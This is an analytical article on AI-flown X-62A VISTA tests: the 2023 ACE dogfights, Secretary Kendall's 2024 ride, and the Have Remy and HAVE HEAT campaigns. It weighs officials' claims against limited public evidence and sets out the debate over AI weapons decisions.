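Karlen's figure of 1,200 miles per hour was almost certainly the closing speed. In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Valpiani speaks of aircraft "within 500 feet and 1,200 miles an hour of closure". He was explaining why dogfights demand trust, so his remark doesn't strictly settle what Karlen meant, but two jets flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each would close at exactly that speed. A single jet could hardly dogfight at 1,200 miles per hour,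 because the radius of a level 5 g turn would be about 3.7 miles, compared with 0.9 miles at half the speed.

At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in about 1.1 seconds. If each had been flying at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have met in less than 0.6 seconds.

However, the jets were 1.1 seconds from a collision only if they were 2,000 feet apart and heading straight at each other. If they were instead going to pass 2,000 feet to the side of each other, they would have missed without turning. One jet pulling 5 g toward the other's path would need about five seconds to move 2,000 feet sideways, or about three and a half if both turned inward. A wrong turn could therefore have caused a collision if made five seconds before the pass, but not just before it. The safety pilots would have had to recognize the turn while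 the other jet was still more than a mile and a half away.

### The 21 flights and 100,000 lines of code

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to a Defense Department update reported by DefenseScoop. Defense News places the flights in December, April and September. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 came before the dogfights, but this is probably a misunderstanding, since the department's dates include September.

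Officials never said how many of the 21 flights involved a crewed opponent. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights in December 2022, and the manager of the program that shared the aircraft credited about eight of them to ACE. That leaves nine to 13 flights for April and September together, of which fewer than ten may have been against crewed F-16s. Each flight could have included several fights.

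Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the reprogramming as nearly daily. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Valpiani said engineers could upload changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of the same agent from one fight to the next once it was in the air. Defense News and Air & Space Forces Magazine report that the team sometimes loaded software after takeoff as well, but Valpiani mentioned only switching between versions in the air, and those could already have been on board.

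The number of changed lines of code is better evidence of how quickly the team could work on a real jet than of how much the agents changed. An agent's tactics are in the weights of its neural network, so retraining could alter every maneuver it makes without changing a line of code. Some of the changed lines may also have been unrelated to tactics. Johns Hopkins APL says that for every flight test it coordinated changes to test points, network constraints, control laws and onboard software as well as to the agents.

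### What officials disclosed

Officials refused to give the score. They also left several other facts out of their public accounts, but were not reported to have refused to discuss them.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who won, and how often? | Officials refused to say |
| How many fights were there? | Not stated |
| Which agent flew each fight? | Not stated |
| What counted as a kill? | Not stated |
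| How experienced were the F-16 pilots, and how freely could they fly? | Not stated |
| How did the agent know where its opponent was? | Over a data link |
| How many automatic safety trips occurred? | Not stated |

Valpiani attributed the refusal to "national security reasons". Hefron told Defense One that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". Both men said the agents had performed well.

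Secrecy about the score is understandable, because a win rate against F-16 pilots would help a rival air force judge how advanced the American software was. A rival would probably learn less from the number of safety trips, which mostly reflects how well the agents respected the limits of one test aircraft.

Shield AI states that during its flight tests the AI flew offensive and defensive maneuvers against a crewed F-16. Johns Hopkins APL writes that its algorithms commanded the X-62A, but dates this only to the lead-up to a flight in May 2024. Neither organization says which agent flew which fight in September 2023. A published score that combined several developers' agents would therefore not have shown how good any one of them was.

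The agents got their opponent's position from the opponent itself. Hefron told The War Zone and other outlets that the team had added pods to both aircraft to exchange data on each jet's position and motion. He acknowledged that this might sound like feeding the agent the truth, but said the data contained noise that a simulation might not have. Still, the agent received the F-16's position even when the F-16 was behind the X-62A, and an enemy pilot would not provide that information.

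A later account from the base doesn't quite match Hefron's. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* (August 2026), an Edwards spokesman said people had locked onto the targets in the 2024 dogfights while the AI flew. The team may have changed its procedure after 2023, or the spokesman may have been simplifying. He didn't explain how a person would have locked on, and the Air Force didn't announce a new radar for the X-62A until December 2025. Hefron's explanation is more specific, and he was running the program when he gave it.

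### Later statements about who won

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had hinted at a result before the announcement. At a conference in December 2023, he said DARPA had just briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. According to DefenseScoop, he said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't identify the test, so he could have meant the September flights or simulations, in which an earlier agent had beaten a pilot 5–0.

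Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, comparing a few tenths of a second for the best pilot with a microsecond for the AI. This exaggerates the difference. A computer may calculate a command that quickly, but Falco, the agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, changed its commands only about ten times a second. An aircraft also takes time to respond. Still, an advantage of a tenth or two of a second could decide who gets the first shot.

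The Associated Press went further in May 2024, reporting that some versions of the AI being tested on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots" (Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader*, 2024). It named no source for this and gave no scores. The claim would be true if one version had won once, so it doesn't show that the agents usually won.

Kendall himself gave a more modest assessment that month, calling recent engagements against an experienced F-16 pilot "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*. This is the most informative public statement about how the agents performed in real flight, because it comes from a named official with access to the program and refers to actual engagements. But it concerns the 2024 flights, and the agents may have changed considerably since September.

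Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's fighter pilot AI won 99.9 percent of its engagements. He didn't say who the opponents were or whether the fights took place in simulation or in the air. An agent would need about 3,000 wins in a row to support that rate at 95 percent confidence. ACE's 21 flights can't have included nearly that many fights, so the number must come mostly or entirely from simulation.

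### The flights in 2024

DARPA announced that demonstrations of autonomous combat were continuing in 2024. Hefron planned more fights against F-16s to refine the technology and try other scenarios. He also told Breaking Defense that the ACE team hoped to show a human and an AI pilot dogfighting together, which would have come closer to the program's original goal.

Little has been published about what followed. Johns Hopkins APL reports a series of tests beginning in April 2024, before Kendall's flight on May 2. The Associated Press wrote at the time of Kendall's flight that there had been about two dozen similar flights since the first AI dogfight. If so, ACE had at least doubled its total in eight months. But the reporter may have confused the later flights with the total DARPA had announced in April, which was 21, suspiciously close to two dozen.

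DARPA's later summary of the program confirms that the demonstrations continued in 2024 but gives no dates, number of fights or results. It also doesn't mention a human and an AI pilot fighting on the same side.

### The unused safety switch

In the Air Force's announcement, Kohler wrote that the safety pilots never needed their switch during the dogfights. This presumably means they never had to use it for safety. In the December flights, a pilot flew the jet to each starting point before an agent took over. If the crews did the same in September, they routinely ended the agent's control after each fight.

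The unused switch is evidence in the agents' favor, because the two pilots on board could have stopped any fight, including the nose-to-nose passes, and had little reason to be lenient with unproven software. A speaker in DARPA's video also said the campaign produced no violations of the training rules. That is a stricter standard, since an agent can break a distance or altitude rule without alarming the pilots.

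But the F-16 pilot could also end a fight by turning away or calling a stop by radio, especially in the defensive setups, where that pilot had the most control over the distance between the aircraft. If the F-16 pilot broke off because the agent looked unsafe, the pilots in the X-62A would not use their switch.

An automatic safety trip disconnects the agent without any action by the pilot, so it would also leave the switch unused. Defense News reported that the pilots "never had to take over flying", which, taken literally, would rule out trips as well. Kohler's statement is narrower and would be true even if trips had been frequent. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published a count, so one can conclude only that no pilot on board chose to stop an agent for safety reasons during the dogfights.

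### How little 21 flights can prove

Suppose that all 21 flights had passed without any unplanned disconnection, either by a pilot or by an automatic trip. Nobody has claimed this, but it is about the best safety record the program could have had. If each flight had the same independent probability p of such an event, the chance of 21 flights without one would be

(1 − p)²¹.

At 95 percent confidence, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent per flight.

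| Flights without an event | Highest rate per flight consistent with the record, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With a perfect record over 21 flights, the true problem rate could still be far below 13 percent, but the record would do little to distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. An agent that had a problem on one flight in 100 would have an 81 percent chance of completing all 21 without trouble, and an agent that had a problem on one flight in 20 would still have a 34 percent chance.

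The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests because the 21 flights tested agents from several developers, and engineers changed the software almost daily. Even if three unchanging agents had each flown seven flights, a perfect record would only limit each agent's failure rate to 35 percent. In addition, only some of the flights included the danger of a real opponent.

Counting fights instead of flights would lower the limit to about 1.4 percent per fight, assuming ten fights per flight and 210 fights without an event. But fights on the same flight usually share a pilot and the weather, and often an agent, so ten of them provide less information than ten fights on different days. For example, an agent with a dangerous habit that appears only at low speed could complete all ten without an event if none of them became slow.

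The same problem would affect the score if DARPA released it. If the agents had won 12 of 20 fights, their true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, so they might be clearly worse than the pilots or much better. The score would also depend on the starting positions. An agent that won 90 percent of its offensive starts and 20 percent of its defensive ones would win 76 percent of fights if four in five were offensive, but only 34 percent if four in five were defensive. Hefron was right that a bare answer to "who won?" would mislead people. DARPA could have avoided this by publishing the results for each type of start, but it was unwilling to publish any.

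### A test of the testing method

Hefron's main reply was that ACE had been trying to "establish a pathway to demonstrate that we can safely test these AI agents". By that standard, the September flights succeeded. The school let frequently changed software that nobody could certify fly a real fighter against human pilots at close range, and everyone landed safely. The team could learn how to conduct such a test even if an agent lost or fought badly. The result applies only to the X-62A and its protections.

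A count of safety trips would also show how much the dogfights tested those protections. If there were no trips, the flights provided little evidence that the automatic limits would have stopped an unsafe agent.

Hefron also told Defense News that the key lesson of September was that the team could do this safely and "effectively". The rapid software changes support this claim if he meant that the tests were efficient. If he meant that the agents were effective in combat, the only public evidence is his and Valpiani's statements that they performed well.

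Valpiani told Defense One that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", and that the question was whether an agent achieved the objectives of a fight while following them. The reported absence of rule violations is evidence of compliance, but the results that would show whether the agents achieved their objectives remain classified. A pilot deciding when to leave an agent in control would need those results, broken down by type of fight.

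## Secretary Kendall's flight in May 2024

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, an aerospace engineer and former Army officer, rode in the X-62A while AI agents flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA had announced the first such fights two weeks earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine called Kendall's flight a "high-profile show of confidence". The Air Force let reporters from the Associated Press and NBC watch, on condition that they publish nothing until it was over.

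### In the cockpit

Kendall sat in the front seat and a safety pilot, whom the Air Force did not name, sat behind him. Only one pilot monitored the jet on this flight, compared with two during the September 2023 dogfights.

The flight lasted about an hour. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, an eyewitness report for the Associated Press, Copp (2024) wrote that the jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour and pulled 5 g. If it had held that speed and load in a level turn, it would have flown a circle about 1.6 miles across every 32 seconds.

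The agents were in control for much less than an hour. Kendall told a conference on May 8 that he had seen "10 or a dozen different situations" and had started the automation with a button on his stick, according to DefenseScoop. In an opinion article for Fox News (2024), Rebecca Grant quoted him as saying that it stayed on for "a minute or two" before "you turn it back off". For 10 to 12 situations, that adds up to 10 to 24 minutes. Kendall did not describe playing any other part in flying the jet.

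The Air Force published two accounts of how long the controls went untouched. Hatch and Kozaitis wrote in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that neither man touched them "throughout several test runs". In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, they wrote that this was true for "the entire test flight", and Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force's top leader in a dogfight* repeated this second account. It can't be right, because Grant reports that the takeoff and landing were flown by hand.

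The agent could not have done those parts anyway. *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall Through a Dogfight* (Easley, 2024) reports that Shield AI's agent was a direct descendant of Falco, the AlphaDogfight winner. Brett Darcey, who had moved to Shield AI when it bought Heron Systems, told Easley that the agent "wasn't even built to fly from point A to point B, necessarily". Kendall said he saw three versions of the technology, but no public account makes clear whether all three were Shield AI's.

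### The maneuvers

Officials have not published a list of the test points. Hatch and Kozaitis described them as parts of a dogfight, so some may have ended after a few turns without a winner. In one, the X-62A chased the F-16 in a circle while each tried to get into position to launch a missile, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024). Two similar jets can circle for a long time without either gaining much, and small differences in how well they manage their speed decide which one gets the shot. Neither jet fired live weapons.

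Kendall described another pattern two years later. Both aircraft lost altitude in hard turns until they reached a floor of 10,000 feet, and then "the AI would pop the airplane back up and go back into the maneuver", as Military Times (2026) quoted him. A hard turn slows an aircraft, and a pilot can regain speed by descending, but not at the floor. A human pilot also has to watch the altitude there without losing track of the opponent. Heron's early agents had often dropped below the minimum altitude in the AlphaDogfight Trials, so if Kendall remembered correctly, Falco's descendant had become much better at staying above it.

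The two jets may have come closer to each other than the rules allowed with the secretary on board. Copp wrote that they raced "within 1,000 feet of each other", nearly nose to nose, and Shield AI's criteria for stopping a fight included a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. However, Copp may have been rounding, or the team may have used a different limit that day.

### Preparation in April

On April 9, Kendall told a Senate subcommittee about the planned ride. He said he and the pilot would just watch, and that "hopefully, neither he nor I will be needed to fly the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16 for a Sneak Peek on CCA*.

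The ACE team spent April running what Johns Hopkins APL called "a battery of tests". The laboratory's engineers monitored the safety and training rules in the software and looked for problems before the flight. They had also set up the communication links that let the pilots and the ground test team follow what was happening. Agents that the laboratory had written flew the X-62A in the lead-up to Kendall's flight.

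Johns Hopkins APL did not report how many tests there were, how many were flown or what problems they revealed, so it is uncertain whether the agents had already flown Kendall's test points, though ordinary buildup would make that likely. Rehearsal made the flight safer but less informative about how an agent would handle something new.

### His words and the reporters' words

Kendall's most widely repeated statement, that he would trust the AI with decisions about weapons, is a paraphrase. The table separates direct quotes from reporters' paraphrases. It includes a remark about cost, reported by FLYING, that he made to Senator Susan Collins at the April hearing.

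| Subject | Kendall's quoted words | Copp's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the technology | "It's a security risk not to have it" | |
| Readiness | "not quite ready yet" | "still-learning" |
| Launching weapons | None from 2024 | He would trust the AI to decide "whether or not to launch weapons in war" |
| Human oversight | People "are still responsible for creating, testing and putting those machines out" | There will always be human oversight when weapons are used |
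| Cost | "We have a cost problem with the aircraft that we're buying now" (before the flight) | Smaller, cheaper AI-controlled jets are the way ahead |

The Associated Press's paraphrase of Kendall varied between versions. PBS carried the agency's report without the words "in war", and the agency's video text, published by TEGNA, described Kendall as trusting the AI "to fire weapons". An AI could fire weapons on someone else's decision, so this wording does not necessarily mean that Kendall would trust it to decide whether to launch them.

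Kendall's trust in the AI is compatible with his promise of oversight if a person identifies an aircraft as hostile and authorizes an attack before the agent chooses when to shoot. If the agent also chooses the target, oversight has to mean something weaker, such as a person's ability to call off the attack. It is unclear from Copp's report which kind of oversight Kendall meant.

The flight could support only the narrower kind of trust. The agent had one opponent and did not have to work out whether it was an enemy. Grant suggested that the AI had been able to verify the "enemy" plane's identity, but officials have said that the opposing F-16 transmitted its own position in 2023 and that people locked onto the targets in 2024.

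Kendall went further in July 2026, after he had left office, when he said that if AI does a better job than a person of "deciding who to kill", people should "let the AI do it". He added that "you got to be confident of that" and called for testing to verify that the software does what its designers intended. By then he also described the agent as already "as good as our best pilots at this at least". This was a stronger claim than he made in 2024, when he described a roughly even fight against one very good pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience.

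Kendall wanted uncrewed jets to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated to be less than $28 million each. His flight provided no evidence about whether that was possible, because the X-62A is a modified crewed fighter.

### Objections to AI weapons decisions

Copp contrasted Kendall's statement with a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Task & Purpose cited an October 2023 joint appeal in which the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC asked governments for international rules on autonomous weapons and wrote that "human control must be retained in life and death decisions". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for such rules, had responded to a different Air Force story by objecting that these weapons rely on data that "reduces people to objects".

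These positions predated the flight. They are weak objections to the flight itself, because it involved simulated weapons and a safety pilot who could take over, but they do apply to the decision that Copp reported Kendall would entrust to the AI.

On May 8 Kendall replied to such concerns in general terms. He said the United States would comply with the laws of armed conflict but still had to work out how to apply them to automated machines. He said the people who build, test and use the machines remain responsible, and "we have to figure out how to hold those people accountable".

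This addresses accountability, which determines who answers for a wrongful attack, but the ICRC's question was about human control, which is supposed to prevent one. Investigators might establish which officer sent out a drone even though nobody had a chance to stop it from firing. Kendall's promise of human oversight is closer to what the ICRC asked about, but he didn't explain how much time or information the human would have.

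The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from military competition. Kendall warned that adversaries might use such weapons without regard for collateral damage because doing so gives them an "operational advantage". The UN and the ICRC argued that clear international limits would benefit every state. Kendall's worry is reasonable because compliance would be hard to verify. From outside, a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that doesn't. But this is a reason to negotiate limits early, before air forces come to depend on drones that act without approval.

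Test officials gave a more practical reply. Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, told Prince that the work followed the Defense Department's AI principles, which he listed as responsible, repeatable, traceable, governable and equitable. Col. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in the same article that one can ask a machine-learning algorithm to do the same thing twice and "potentially get two completely different outcomes". Repeatability, at least, was therefore still a goal for this kind of software.

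### The flight as evidence

The flight shows that the responsible officials considered the risk acceptable for the head of their own service, even with only one pilot on board, although an accident would have killed or injured him in front of the press and might have ended the program. Kendall said he "wasn't terribly worried about the risk of the autonomy".

However, they could be confident without trusting the agent, because the X-62A's protections were meant to keep the crew safe even if the software performed poorly. The team also had more than a year of flights behind it. Kendall's ride is therefore better evidence of trust in the whole test arrangement than in the AI. There was also some pressure to go ahead, since he had announced the ride to the Senate.

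The flight adds little evidence of how well the agents fought. Kendall gave no score, and 12 situations are too few to estimate a win rate precisely. If all 12 were complete fights and the agents won six, their true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 percent. If each of three versions won two of four fights, the range for each would be about 7 to 93 percent. The team had also chosen the agents and test points in advance and had good reason to bring versions that worked.

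Kendall added that the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot. This is plausible, but he was extrapolating from the only pilot he had seen it fight. He was a passenger in a hard-turning jet and an advocate of the technology, so his impression is a poor substitute for the recorded data.

The reporters' presence made the demonstration somewhat more credible than a press release, because the Air Force would have struggled to hide an accident or an early return to base. But reporters on the ground could not easily tell who was winning a dogfight, much less whether a safety trip had disconnected an agent. The Air Force has not said whether any trips occurred.

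### Did it change budgets or pilots' attitudes?

A demonstration can influence people even if it adds little data. The secretary defends the Air Force's budget before Congress, and after the flight he could speak about the technology from experience. Riding in the jet also showed that he was willing to take some of the risk himself, which is more persuasive than praising the agents from an office. A single vivid event can also change pilots' minds. The video of the automatic ground collision system rescuing a student had helped win over F-16 pilots, but it showed the system preventing a real crash, while Kendall's flight was a planned exercise.

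Companies quickly used the flight for publicity. The next day, Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) promoted the company's software for the aircraft, and Shield AI later reposted Easley's article on its site.

There is no good public evidence that the flight changed the budget. The Air Force had already requested about $577 million for its uncrewed combat jets in 2025, an increase of $170 million, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Will Fly In AI-Controlled F-16* (2024). It had also planned to spend $8.9 billion on them over five years, and in April Kendall had chosen Anduril and General Atomics to build the next aircraft. The flight helped to publicize these plans. The X-62A later received an upgrade, but Col. Maryann Karlen, by then the Test Pilot School's commandant, told Air Force Materiel Command that it was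 needed to continue developing AI and autonomy, a reason that would have applied without Kendall's flight.

The evidence about pilots is no better, because no published survey compares their trust before and after the flight. Copp found that pilots at Edwards knew they might be training their replacements but would not want to face an enemy's AI aircraft without having their own. These pilots were already working with the technology, so their views are weak evidence of what pilots in ordinary squadrons think. Kendall said the flight "reinforced my belief" in the progress of autonomous aviation, so he already held that view beforehand.

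More than two years later, the Air Force was still trying to persuade its people to trust AI. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reported an expert's view that the service must build trust in AI. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reported that Kendall said that July he hoped simulations and exercises would build operators' trust in the new uncrewed jets. Such practice would let pilots see for themselves where an agent fails, which they could not learn from seeing him smile after his X-62A flight.

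## Missile evasion and sensor-guided intercepts on the X-62A

The agents that fought crewed F-16s in 2023 received their opponent's position over a data link, and dogfighting was their only task. Lockheed Martin developed the agents for two later X-62A campaigns, which tested other tasks. In Have Remy, flown in fall 2025, agents tried to dodge a simulated missile. In HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, an agent used a real infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet trainer.

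### How Have Remy trained its agents

Have Remy was a project for graduating students at the Test Pilot School, who worked throughout 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) explains that the students named it after the rat in *Ratatouille*, who cooks by controlling a chef's movements. The agent had to fly the jet clear of a surface-to-air missile without the pilot's help.

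Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares automatic missile evasion to Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground. The comparison is fair with respect to the pilot's role, since both systems step in only during an emergency. But Auto GCAS can use a map to locate the ground, while a missile evasion system depends on a warning, and a false warning would trigger an unnecessary violent maneuver. After a real missile misses, it may also be impossible to tell whether the maneuver caused the miss.

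According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin first trained dozens of agents in simplified missile scenarios with domain randomization. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators. At the last level, students sat in the cockpit and watched the agents perform the maneuvers planned for the real flights. At least five agents reached the aircraft.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that students shaped the agents' training in hours, using billions of simulated missions. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* attributes this speed to graphics processors, which replaced the ordinary processors Skunk Works had used before.

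### Dodging a simulated missile

The agents made about half a dozen flights. As in the ACE flights, the crew loaded an agent from a tablet and gave it control. The agent then responded to a simulated missile, and the crew took back control once the missile had hit or missed, or if the agent exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight.

There was no physical missile for the onboard AI to detect, although Defense One wrote that it "detected the missile". OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, said that a warning came in and the aircraft responded. It is unclear how much else the AI knew. If it received the missile's exact position and speed, it had far better information than a pilot gets from a real warning system.

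A fighter can't outrun such a missile, but it can turn more tightly. The radius of a turn is

R = V²/a,

where V is the speed and a is the sideways acceleration. A missile flying at 1,000 meters per second and pulling 40 g turns with a radius of about 2,550 meters. For an F-16 flying at 250 meters per second and pulling just under 6 g, the radius is about 1,100 meters. The pilot therefore tries to turn so late that the missile can't follow. If the turn comes too early, the missile has time to correct its path, and if it comes too late, the aircraft won't have moved far enough.

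The agents pulled just under 6 g, which Autonomy Global describes as the aircraft's limit, and had to stay above a minimum speed. An ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g, which would reduce the turn radius in this example to about 700 meters. An agent that failed to escape on the X-62A might therefore have escaped in an ordinary F-16.

Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but sometimes did things he didn't recognize as missile evasion. To go left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, described a case where the agent instead banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then went into a dive.

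The maneuver may have been good against the missile. But people tolerate much less negative g than positive g, so developers of an agent for crewed jets have to account for the crew in its reward. Uncrewed jets don't have this problem, and Sanchez said Skunk Works would apply what it learned to them too.

### Have Remy's results

The project's participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to the real aircraft. They wanted to find out whether their training method could close the gap between simulation and flight, and stressed that avoiding every missile had not been the goal. Evasion was impossible in some scenarios, and they published no evasion rate.

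This is a reasonable goal, but it also requires numbers. The team could have run the same scenarios in the simulator and in the air and compared how often the agents escaped. The impossible scenarios would have lowered both rates equally. If one agent had escaped 80 of 100 missiles in flight, its true escape rate would probably have been between 71 and 87 percent, a range narrow enough to reveal a large drop from simulation. However, the test points covered several agents, and Autonomy Global reports that engineers updated the software almost overnight between flights, so each version probably flew far fewer than 100 test points.

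Lockheed Martin developed algorithms to measure how closely an agent's flying matched its simulated performance, and the students gave feedback on them. The company hasn't released those measurements, which would be the best evidence for its claim of "robust" transfer.

Academic researchers have published an evasion rate for a similar task, though only in simulation. Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, trained an agent on a detailed F-16 model against missiles that flew at 800 to 1,400 meters per second and could pull 40 to 50 g. The agent evaded 81 percent of missiles detected 5 to 15 kilometers away and 85 percent of those detected beyond 8 kilometers. If the detection distances were evenly spread, it evaded only about 71 percent of those detected within 8 kilometers, a distance a missile covers in eight seconds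 at 1,000 meters per second.

A successful transfer also doesn't show how much randomization the agents needed. For example, van Hamersveld and colleagues trained a very cautious agent to give their interceptor drone the best chance of working in the real world, and they stopped developing others once it had flown successfully. They suggested that future work find the point at which an agent fails to transfer. The X-62A's protections would make it a good aircraft for those tests.

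Besides maneuvering to evade a missile, pilots release flares and chaff (strips that confuse radar) and jam the missile or the radar guiding it, as The Aviationist points out. The published accounts of Have Remy describe only maneuvers. An agent that also controlled the other defenses would have to decide when to use a limited supply of them, and testers would need a convincing model of how the missile reacts to them.

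### Finding a target by its heat

HAVE HEAT replaced simulated target data with data from a real sensor. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track system that detects and follows heat sources in the sky. This type of sensor emits no signal that could alert the target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. It can also help find stealthy aircraft, whose shape and materials hide them from radar.

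The drawback is that heat shows a target's direction but not its distance. At 20 nautical miles, a sensor that measures direction to within 0.1 degrees would fix the target's position to within about 210 feet sideways, but the same reading would fit a target at 10 miles or at 30. This problem doesn't appear in a simulator that supplies exact coordinates.

An aircraft can estimate range by moving and seeing how the direction changes. If the X-62A moves a distance d to the side and the target stays still, the range is approximately

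r = d/Δθ,

where Δθ is the change in direction in radians. For a target 20 nautical miles away, moving 1 mile sideways changes the direction by about 2.9 degrees. An error of 0.1 degrees in that change puts the range off by about 0.7 miles, or more than 4,000 feet. The target's own movement can cause a much larger error. If it moves half a mile in the same direction as the X-62A, the change in direction is only half as large, and an agent that assumed a stationary target would put it 40 miles away.

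If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the X-62A cannot determine the range from the target's direction alone. The target's position relative to the X-62A is r₀ + vt, where r₀ is its initial relative position and v is its relative velocity. A target twice as far away with twice the relative velocity would be at 2(r₀ + vt), which is always in the same direction as the first. The X-62A has to maneuver to tell the two apart. But a simple way to reach a moving target is to fly so that its direction stays constant as the distance shrinks, and this provides very little information about range.

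An agent could hit a target this way without knowing the range, but an intercept usually ends with a turn to a useful position, and the range determines when to start turning. Two jets closing head-on at 900 knots cover a nautical mile every four seconds, so if the range estimate is off by 2 nautical miles, the agent will turn eight seconds too early or too late.

Clouds can also block the sensor's view of the target, as can the X-62A itself, because the pod hangs under the aircraft. An agent that relies on a sensor needs a memory of where the target was heading and has to maneuver to keep the target in view or bring it back into view.

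Van Hamersveld and colleagues built a drone that used a filter to estimate its target's relative position from successive camera sightings. The reward strongly encouraged the agent to keep the target in sight. This makes the agent less likely to lose the target, but it may also discourage a better turn that would hide the target for a few seconds.

Lockheed Martin hasn't explained how its own agent handled these problems, saying only that the agent used classified data from the sensor. The pod may have estimated the target's range and path, which would have been some of the hardest parts of the task. Chase Kohler, the spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI locked onto the targets itself.

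### The 27 intercepts

The X-62A flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The target was a T-38 with a pilot on board, as AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) also reports. Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful and says the agent flew the jet into a "tactical intercept position". It doesn't give the position's distance or angle from the T-38, or say how long the agent had to hold it.

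The company also doesn't say how many attempts the agent made. If it made 27 attempts and all succeeded, one could be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 11 percent of similar intercepts. If the 27 were only the successful ones, they would put no upper limit on the failure rate. Ron Fehlen, the Skunk Works manager who announced the results, said the AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action, but the flights are better evidence of effectiveness than of reliability.

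Still, this was an advance. A year earlier, Search had listed real sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things missing from tests on VISTA, and HAVE HEAT added real sensors. General Atomics and the Air Force had already used the same pod on an MQ-20 drone to detect and track targets, so the main novelty was that an agent on the X-62A used such data to fly a complete intercept.

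No public account says that the T-38 tried to escape or fight back, or that the agent had to choose among several aircraft. If the T-38 flew a predictable path, the agent could lose sight of it briefly and still guess where it would reappear. An enemy pilot who knew about the X-62A might turn sharply while out of its sight, drop flares or fly into a cloud.

| | 2023 dogfights | Have Remy | HAVE HEAT |
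|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent or target | Crewed F-16 | Simulated missile | Crewed T-38 |
| Source of the agent's data about it | Data link | Simulation | Infrared pod on the X-62A |
| Did it fight back? | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Not stated |
| Jamming | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Number of opponents or targets at once | One | Only one mentioned | Only one mentioned |
| Published failure rate | None | None | None |

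### HAVE HOLIDAYS

The Test Pilot School ran a second program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, alongside HAVE HEAT in April 2026. It aimed to connect new software and hardware to the X-62A's mission computer, which uses an open standard so that different suppliers' products can work together. Kohler writes in the Air Force's account that the teams completed all ground testing for both programs within three months.

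InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), which draws on a report by Defense Blog, lists four parts with suitably festive names:

- **HAVE BALLDROP** put an agent on the jet from a developer outside the program's usual main contractors. The agent came from an Air Force Research Laboratory program called xFACTOR.
- **HAVE THANKS** tested BirdBox, open software that helps sensors recognize targets.
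- **HAVE DREIDEL** tested software from 3Laws Robotics that is meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator.
- **HAVE SANTA** added NorthPole, an IBM chip with a design inspired by the brain, and used it to run Lockheed Martin's simulation software and calculate many flight paths in parallel.

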